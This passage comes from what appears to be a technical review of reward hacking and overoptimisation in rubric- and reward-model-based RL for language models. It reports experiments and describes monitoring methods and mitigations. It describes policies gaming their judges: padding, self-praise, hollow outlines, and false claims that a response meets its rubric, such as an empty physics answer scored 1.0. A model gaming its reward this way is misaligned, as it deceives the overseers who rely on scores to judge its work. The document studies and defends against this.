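The same study compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, taken after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning. The supervised version repeated itself least of all ten models, at 63%. The two later versions were also more repetitive with GPT-5 as the judge. Raising the sampling temperature made the supervised version's stories more varied but had little effect on the other two. This fits the idea that training on preferences narrows the range of stories, but the versions also differed in their data and training methods. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) adds that comparing finished models cannot show whether the sameness lies in predictable topics, smoothed-out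 emotion, similar styles or all three.

The best-known claim that models' answers are alike has weaker support. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". More generally, when one model answered the same open-ended prompt 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of prompts.

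Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Answers to the same prompt get high similarity scores simply because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

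Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the two-cluster description was wrong. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the comparison in each one. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the rest used dozens of other images. The models did rely heavily on a single metaphor, but without human answers we can't tell how much more heavily than people would. Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison is better evidence on this point because it includes human stories for the same prompts.

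### A reward that predicts only each prompt's average

A reward score can be calibrated and still provide no training signal if it is constant or varies only between prompts. Suppose raters approve of 80% of a policy's limericks and 40% of its sonnets, and the reward gives every limerick 0.8 and every sonnet 0.4. Its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 from always predicting the overall average of 0.6. But all responses to the same prompt get the same score, so every advantage is zero.

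The average approval for each prompt is therefore a fairer baseline for a training reward than a single constant. Beating only the constant on the Brier score is not enough.

Pooling prompts can hide a worse problem. The next example, also invented, has 100 responses to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Responses that score 0.4 | Responses that score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, with 30 approved | 50, with 20 approved |
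| B | 100, with 30 approved | None |
| C | None | 100, with 70 approved |
| All three | 150, with 60 approved (40%) | 150, with 90 approved (60%) |

The pooled calibration is perfect. But only prompt A has responses with different scores, and raters prefer the lower-scoring ones. If training leads the model to answer prompt A only with responses that score 0.6, the average score for that prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while approval falls from 50% to 40%. Approval across all three prompts falls from 50% to 47%.

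The derivation therefore requires calibration on each prompt separately. Developers rarely have enough labels per prompt to measure this directly, but they can compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reward for limericks and sonnets would give every such pair a probability of 0.5, and on prompt A raters would tend to choose the response with the lower score.

### Telling the causes apart

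Errors among rare high scores and a changed mix of responses both leave the reward miscalibrated on the current policy's outputs. The developer may not notice, because calibration was measured on older responses. The reward can stay calibrated on current outputs when the labels measure something else or the outputs become too alike. To distinguish the first two causes from the last two, a developer can have the original raters judge a random sample of current outputs under the original conditions, then compare their approval with the scores.

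| Cause | Scores and the original raters' approval on current outputs | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Rare high scores | Scores are too high | Older labels show the same error at the top scores |
| Changed mix | Scores are too high | Older labels show no error at the same scores |
| Labels that measure something else | They match | The intended readers approve of fewer of the same outputs |
| Sameness | They match | Readers who see many outputs together find them repetitive |
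| Only the prompt's average | They match when pooled | Scores don't predict choices between responses to the same prompt |

The first comparison needs few labels. With 100 outputs and one rating for each, the margin of error on approval is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal gaps as large as the 26 and 28 points in the examples above. Finding the cause takes more labels, because the developer has to compare old and new approval at the same scores. Comparing at several score levels is also better, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average.

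The gap between reward scores and human ratings can have more than one cause in the same run. Suppose current outputs have an average score of 0.90, the original raters approve of 75% of them, and editors approve of 50%. Lost calibration accounts for 15 points of the 40-point gap between the score and the editors' approval rate, and the difference between the two groups accounts for the other 25. Fresh labels from the original raters could correct the 15-point error, but only labels from editors would correct the rest.

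## Detecting and limiting divergence during training

Fresh labels from the original raters show whether the reward model's scores still match the raters' approval, but few developers can afford to collect them at every checkpoint. Between rounds of labelling, they can use a stronger language model as a reference judge and compare its scores with the training reward. Language models judged response quality in the experiments below, so the curves show when the two models' scores start to diverge, and people might agree with either model.

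### The two-curve test

The test has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts that the policy will not train on.
2. Every 20 to 50 updates, save a checkpoint and generate responses to those prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. Score the responses with the training reward and with a reference judge from a different model family.
4. Plot both averages against the training step, together with the average response length.
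5. Apply a stopping rule written before the run began.

The prompts have to stay the same, or a harder batch could look like a decline. The reference judge scores only the responses to these prompts, so it can cost much more per response than the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, at 20 times the cost per input token of the training judge, GPT-4o-mini.

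A simple rule is to stop training when three checkpoints in a row fail to beat the best earlier reference score by at least 0.005, and to keep the checkpoint with that best score. The table applies this rule to a medical run from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The training judge's scores were still rising near the end of the run, so they gave no reason to stop.

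| Step | Reference judges' score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 |
| 150 | 0.358 | 0.275 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.280 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 |

The rule stops the run at step 400 and keeps the checkpoint from step 250. The score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark on which GPT-4.1 graded the responses against physicians' rubrics, fell from 0.291 at step 250 to 0.277 at step 450, which supports keeping the earlier checkpoint. The example uses a finished run, so it shows how the rule works but not how reliable it is.

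The rule waits for three checkpoints because small changes are mostly noise. If the change in score between two checkpoints varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change over 300 prompts has a standard error of 0.012. When developers pick the checkpoint with the highest of ten noisy scores, that score also overstates how good the checkpoint is, so they should report its final score on a second set of prompts.

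### False credit from the training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data-labelling company Scale AI, wanted to separate real improvement from credit that the training judge gave by mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge that checked responses against the rubric's criteria.

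The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's responses, the weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any gap in scores came from how the models applied the criteria.

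Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated how much of that credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose a response newly earns credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%. A criterion that only two panel models reject does not count as exploited, which keeps the estimate low.

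With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

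This was hard to predict from the weak judge's 83% agreement. Before training, the judge wrongly gave credit on only 10% of medical criteria, but the policy met few criteria at that stage, so these errors made up roughly a third of all the credit the judge gave. The agreement figure obscures them because it also counts correct rejections.

A rising rate of false credits can be misleading late in a run. Once the policy has learned the easy criteria, few real gains remain, so the rate can rise even if the number of false credits falls. For example, if false credits fall from 39 in 100 new credits to 13 in 20, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Developers should plot the number of false credits as well as the rate.

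HealthBench scores provide separate evidence that the policy in the weak-judge medical run got worse after its peak. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the paper's scores imply 19%. The policy still scored well above the starting model. The strong-judge run finished at 0.316, close to its best score.

The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts on other models' responses with those of medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to the criteria experts passed and those they failed. The panel members and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, all scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Because the panel members matched experts no better than the strong judge did, some of the "false" credit in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's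 mistake.

GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of the 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving two examples when the criterion required three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

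### The self-internalization gap

Running three reference judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs only the policy. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the probability that it assigns to the same text with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

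If every token has a probability of 0.30 with the rubric and 0.20 without it, the gap in log probability is −0.41 per token. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.27, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

With the weak judge, the gap narrowed at first, then levelled off or widened. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This match in timing is better evidence than the gap's correlation with the panel's score, which was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run, because any two curves that rise and then flatten tend to correlate strongly.

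The measure works only if the policy can write a good response when it sees the rubric. The panel scored medical responses at 0.75 to 0.83 when the policy saw the rubric, and always below 0.40 when it did not. A small model might not follow a rubric for fiction as well. The measure also cannot detect a fault that the rubric leaves out, and it does not apply to a scalar reward model, which has no written criteria to show the policy.

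### Rubrics that reward presence more than they penalise faults

In the strong-judge medical run, the training judge and the panel gave similar scores, and the gap between them kept narrowing to the end. Yet the policy's responses got worse on another test. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model with the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. No people took part in either comparison.

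Without the rubrics, the panel models rated the trained model higher only for completeness, which rose from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers think the rubrics' contents explain much of this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The facts a medical answer should include are easy to list, but nobody can list every way the answer might mislead or ramble.

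Suppose a rubric has nine presence criteria and one criterion against false claims, each with a weight of 1. A short, accurate answer that covers three of the nine points scores 4/10. A long answer that covers six points but includes a false claim scores 6/10. The criterion against false claims would need a weight above 3 for the short answer to win. In the actual run, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers did not retrain with a different balance, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

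The instructions for judging without rubrics also put long answers at a disadvantage. Judges had to base the factual score on the number of false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. At the same error rate, a longer answer contains more false claims. As responses met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Some of the fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect longer responses.

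On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating without rubrics fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Responses there also became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts, which is a more likely reason for the smaller drop than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. The paper links the weaker effects on HealthBench to those rubrics, but they cannot explain these ratings, because the policy had trained on the original rubrics and the judges saw none. Only human raters can show whether patients would prefer the shorter answers.

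### Rubric Dropout

Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organised", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* tries to make such habits harder to learn by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, while keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

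Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the largest model.

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
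| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA (science) | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science policy trained with dropout still lost 16.4 points after its peak and finished near 53%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5%, so a good stopping rule would have helped more than dropout. Dropout is more useful when a developer can run the reference judge only occasionally and may miss the peak.

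Some of the smaller gains could be chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half its criteria dropped had two runs, which averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The model without dropout averaged 23.2%. The paper's main table uses the first run and reports a gain of 3.0 points, but the second run shows no gain. The seven-point gain in science is much larger than the difference between the two runs, but the two-point gain in medicine is smaller.

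A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while block dropout does so 50%. Block dropout beat independent dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is based on the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs, and independent dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs.

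Dropout multiplies every expected advantage by the same factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a shortcut that earns extra credit under the full rubric still earns it on average. Dropout also adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

### Whether a biased reference judge can produce the same curves

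Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference judge cannot make its curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. If a judge scores every response five points too low, its curve sits five points lower but keeps its shape. This holds when the bias is the same size on every response, but many biases depend on what the response contains. For example, a judge that deducts points for length will deduct more on average as responses get longer during training, even if its rule stays the same.

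In this invented example, the reference judge deducts 0.02 for every 100 words above 300.

| Checkpoint | Average words | Training score | True quality | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Early | 400 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Middle | 600 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Late | 800 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The reference score rises, peaks and then falls, even though quality never declines. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest reference score would miss some real improvement.

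Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the judge's errors change with the policy's responses, so they also looked at the responses. Late responses in the runs without dropout were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which is good evidence that quality really fell. But in science, where the score fell most, every late response also reached the length limit. They did not compare early and late responses of similar length, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from length.

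Developers can test for this bias by lengthening responses from an early checkpoint without adding content, then scoring them again. If the reference score drops about as much as it did during training, length alone could explain the decline. But padding can make responses worse, so human raters should compare the longer versions with the originals.

### Reproducing known biases

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit the judge, which makes detectors hard to evaluate. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

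reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features tested were particular words, warm phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Qwen3.5-27B supplied the ordinary score and checked for the feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with each bias separately on instruction-following tasks and on medical conversations, for a total of eight runs. It learned to exploit the bias in six.

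The researchers dated the start of exploitation using thresholds fixed in advance. The average bonus had to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the feature had to appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the top-scoring responses. They tried all 12 combinations and took the most common starting step. The 12 estimates fell within 4 steps of each other in one run but spread over 142 steps in another. Developers writing a stopping rule could also try several thresholds to see how much the stopping point depends on them.

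| Bias and task | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm phrases, medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words, medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise, medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses before exploitation began. Features about equally common in both groups spread early. Self-praise was rarer in successful responses and took more than 450 steps to spread, so a few hundred steps without trouble do not show that a reward is safe.

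A policy could exploit a bias and still improve. The medical model trained with the word bias scored 44.4 on HealthBench, up from 42.8 before training, but training without a bias raised the score to 47.4. The model trained to praise itself fell to 36.1.

The choice of reference judge also matters. The instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bias saw its score fall from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but rise from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

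They also built a detector, an agent that reads the training logs, compares checkpoints and runs its own analyses without seeing the ordinary score or the bonus. The best version found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when exploitation began was off from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that judged samples from each checkpoint in isolation missed exploitation in three of the six runs. A steady increase in self-satisfied closing sentences is easier to recognise than a single one, which may look harmless. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it does not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

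### Regrading responses that claim to be correct

A policy can also earn credit by stating that its response meets the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, which compared two ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated complete responses from a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the teacher's predictions for each next token. Both policies then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

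After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 75.2% of responses from the policy that had imitated complete responses and 1.7% of responses from the other policy. When asked for a physics derivation, the first policy wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. It gave no derivation but scored 1.0, while the other policy gave explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

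The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score of the policy that had imitated complete responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other policy's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and the rest came from a check of its quotations. The judge could therefore reject most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them.

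The researchers regraded only flagged responses, so the second policy's score could hardly change, whatever other shortcuts it used. In a separate test on held-out questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every response using similar instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models from the two methods scored 0.815 and 0.829, so the gap was much smaller.

The habit may have started with the teacher's instructions to maximise the rubric score. When the researchers removed that instruction in another run, the policy that imitated complete responses developed a different shortcut. It wrote outlines with instructions to "provide a quantitative example" but didn't provide one. Regrading lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.362.

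Regrading takes little extra work because it uses saved responses and the existing judge. Developers should regrade every response, including some from early checkpoints, to see how much the stricter instructions lower ordinary scores.

### KL penalties, ensembles and length controls

A KL penalty limits good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. The four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, and the default in *OPD Before RL* was 0.001. Both studies found exploitation, but neither reports a run without the penalty, so their results don't show how much exploitation it prevented. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

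The penalty is also weak against short phrases. Suppose the starting model would add a false claim of compliance to one response in a million. Making the claim almost certain adds 13.8 to the logarithm in the penalty. If the claim gains 0.5 in reward, a β of 0.01 subtracts only 0.14, so the claim still increases the net reward. A β of 0.1 subtracts 1.38, which outweighs the gain, but the same penalty would discourage any useful change that was equally unlikely at the start. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figures.

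An ensemble combines several reward models or judges so that one model's error counts for less. If three judges each wrongly credited 10% of unmet criteria and their errors were independent, all three would make the same mistake on only 0.1%, but real judges share many errors. The three models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria. Their unanimous verdicts matched the experts' with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than the best single member. That test measured grading accuracy on fixed responses, and none of the four studies trained a policy against an ensemble. Yang and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

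Length controls can stop a policy from earning credit by writing more. They do little to stop it from claiming compliance in a single sentence, and the default settings in *OPD Before RL* already penalised overlong responses. A hard limit does not prevent padding, as the science policy in *Rubric Dropout* used all the space it was allowed. Length penalties can also remove useful content, since responses may grow even when the reward is always correct, as they did in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment when the answer key was used for scoring.

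Developers can also add criteria that penalise specific faults, such as padding or unsupported claims. These criteria directly address the imbalance in the rubric, but they cover only faults that someone has already noticed.

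## Refreshing the reward with new expert judgements

Stopping a run when the reference score falls preserves the best checkpoint, but the policy learns nothing more. To train it further, developers need a reward that scores its current outputs correctly. They usually have to ask the chosen experts to judge some of those outputs.

### Why a reward goes stale

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward fitted to the starting policy's responses generally differs from one fitted to the current policy's responses, and that this error carries over into the policy's updates.

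The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels after every few policy updates, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This beat the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but weighting cannot add information that the labels lack. If only 10 of 1,000 labelled responses are of a kind that now makes up 80% of the policy's outputs, those ten will carry 80% of the weight. The whole set is then about as informative as 16 equally weighted labels.

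*EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that fixed rubrics, too, often stop separating good responses from bad ones as the policy changes. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a model that writes the rubrics, using pairs of the policy's own outputs. This keeps the criteria current, but it adds new human judgement only if people label the pairs.

The direct way to refresh a reward model is to have people label new outputs. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022 by collecting responses from their best current policy and training a new reward model on human labels for them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) points out that human annotators often cannot keep up with repeated rounds of labelling during training. Labels can also come too late. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations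 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that feedback has trouble correcting a reward's errors once the policy stops producing varied responses. For example, raters cannot choose a plain ending over a showy one if the policy no longer writes plain endings.

### The update cycle

The cycle has five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward for a set number of updates.
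2. Have the expert judge a small sample of new outputs.
3. Continue if the expert's average score has held up, and stop if it has fallen.
4. After stopping, collect expert judgements on a larger sample of current outputs.
5. Update the reward and resume training.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep the old labels and which version of the policy to resume from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested both choices over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added labels for responses to 1,000 instructions.

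Training the reward on the labels from all rounds worked best. In the first round, the simulated labeller's scores turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth they stayed positive. Gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Part of the benefit probably came from having more labels, because when Wolf and colleagues trained the reward on a constant-size sample from all the rounds, it did only slightly better than when trained on the newest labels alone.

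Restarting from the original model was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting takes more computing time but no extra expert judgements. These models were very small, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

### Expert feedback on stories and research plans

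*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested the cycle on two open-ended tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. Stronger models replaced human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans, writing a detailed critique of each output and scoring it from 0 to 100. The proxy reward came from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

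No people judged the stories or plans. The story expert's instructions also included particular preferences, such as a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, which compares each method with training directly on the expert's scores:

gap recovered = (S_method − S_start) / (S_direct − S_start)

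Here S is the expert's average score for either the method being tested, the starting policy or the directly trained policy. Direct training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

| Method | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
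| Proxy with updated rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on smaller sets of written feedback | About 80% | 100% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on larger sets of written feedback | 100% | 100% |

Even the result in the first row depended on the expert, because Ye and Benton used it to score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the checkpoint from before the policy's score fell. Without those checks, a developer could have trained past the point where the score peaked.

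To update a rubric, the expert model read ten outputs with its own grades and the proxy's, then wrote new grading instructions. Ye and Benton generated several versions, 20 for stories and 10 for plans, and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. The story run used about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of the number needed for direct training. But performance hardly improved after the first update, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Putting graded examples into a single prompt for all tasks was also largely ineffective. Choosing especially uncertain or disputed outputs for feedback worked no better than choosing at random.

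Fine-tuning taught the proxy to reproduce the expert's critique and score. For stories, the smallest setting used 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 for each update, and recovered about 80% of the gap. The largest used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 for each update, and recovered all of it. Fine-tuning on a few examples initially made the story proxy agree less with the expert, so a small first set can do harm.

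The written critiques mattered more than the scores. In another test on stories, the proxy saw only the critiques while it generated its own gradings for training. This also recovered about 80% of the gap with the smallest amount of data, so human experts might be able to supply comments without numerical scores. A proxy that learned only from the scores overoptimised within 200 steps after every update, even though it had as much data as the largest setting. However, the score-only proxy also output a number directly, while the others wrote out a judgement first, which may have made them harder to exploit.

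Explanations made reward models less accurate in LitBench, but GPT-4.1 wrote those explanations for choices other people had made. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the same expert wrote the critique and gave the score, so the critique was more likely to contain the real reasons for the score.

The results come from one or two runs per method. Longer direct training made the outputs become too alike, so the researchers chose by hand where to stop it, and that choice sets the 100% mark. The directly trained policy may also have learned to exploit the Claude expert's own errors. A method could therefore recover 100% of the gap by exploiting the same errors, without pleasing human readers.

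### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton used the advantage correlation to choose between proxies before training. For each prompt, it measures how closely the proxy's advantages follow the expert's, and then it averages over prompts:

ρ = average over prompts of [mean(A_expert × A_proxy) / (σ_expert × σ_proxy)]

Here A is an advantage, and σ is the standard deviation of the advantages for a prompt. The four lighthouse drafts have proxy advantages of +1.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −1.25. If an expert scores them 60, 70, 50 and 40, the expert advantages are +5, +15, −5 and −15. The mean product of the proxy and expert advantages is 7.5, and their standard deviations are 0.90 and 11.2, so the correlation is 0.74.

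A short derivation shows why this should predict the first steps of training. The expert's average score for one prompt is the sum of each response's probability times its expert score. Suppose a small update changes each probability p(y) in proportion to the proxy's advantage, with η as the step size:

change in p(y) ≈ η × p(y) × A_proxy(y)

The expert's average score then changes by:

Σ η × p(y) × A_proxy(y) × R_expert(y) = η × mean(A_proxy × A_expert) = η × ρ × σ_expert × σ_proxy

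The second step can replace the expert's raw score R with an advantage because the proxy's advantages average zero, so subtracting a constant from R doesn't change the result. In the example, all four drafts start at 25%. With η at 0.1, draft A rises to 28.1% and D falls to 21.9%, which raises the expert's average from 55 to 55.75. A small step raises the expert's score if the correlation is positive and lowers it if the correlation is negative.

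The average correlation over many prompts is less reliable, because it gives every prompt equal weight. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 on nine prompts where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and −0.5 on a tenth prompt where the standard deviation is 40. The average correlation is then 0.4. But if the proxy's advantages have the same spread on every prompt, the loss on the tenth prompt outweighs the gains on the other nine, and the expert's average score falls.

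The measure worked best for comparing proxies of the same kind. Among rubrics, a higher starting correlation usually led to a better policy. Prompts with graded examples could also have a high correlation, but policies overoptimised against them sooner than against rubrics.

A proxy's initial correlation with the expert was also a poor guide to how long they would keep agreeing. When Ye and Benton trained new story policies from scratch, proxies from the first, second and third rounds had similar correlations near the starting policy, but after several hundred steps the later proxies agreed better with the expert. Only policies trained on the second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gap.

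In the later rounds of the story run with rubrics, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's score fell. A related estimate, calculated from the training gradients, nearly always predicted a rise, even when the score was falling. At step 560 of one run, it predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than the expert's scores showed.

Ye and Benton suggest that scores can collapse much faster than they rise, because a policy can suddenly become incoherent or write at excessive length. In another run, scores dropped sharply at step 700 because outputs were very long and switched between languages. The derivation assumes that each response's probability changes independently, but an update to shared parameters can also make unsampled responses likely. A developer who monitors only the correlation could miss such a collapse, so the expert still has to judge new outputs.

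### Using expert writing in place of new labels

Good human writing is already plentiful and can supply comparisons without anyone grading the policy's outputs. Li, Jin and colleagues tried this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed a section from a published computer science paper, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and treated the published section as the better one.

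Verdicts from off-the-shelf judges contradicted that assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges, and in direct comparisons they preferred the model-written section between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. With rubrics written for each paper, the model-written section always scored higher. Li and colleagues conclude that such judges under-credit expert writing, but no humans compared these pairs. Another language model, Muse Spark 1.1, had chosen the papers for their writing quality. On stories by prize-winning novelists, Muse Spark's scores under the first rubrics already favoured the human text slightly.

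To correct the judge, the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics, aiming to raise the scores of human-written sections relative to model-written ones. On held-out papers, the model-written sections originally scored 4.2 points higher; after the revisions, the human-written sections scored 2.8 points higher. The original rubrics listed facts that a section should contain, which rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper. The revised rubrics also gave credit for leaving out material that belonged elsewhere.

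For most of the training, the researchers alternated between fitting a rubric generator against the current writer, Qwen3.5-27B, and training the writer on the resulting rubrics. The table shows the writer's scores for paper sections, with GPT-5.6 as the judge and the human text set to 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (never used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
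| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

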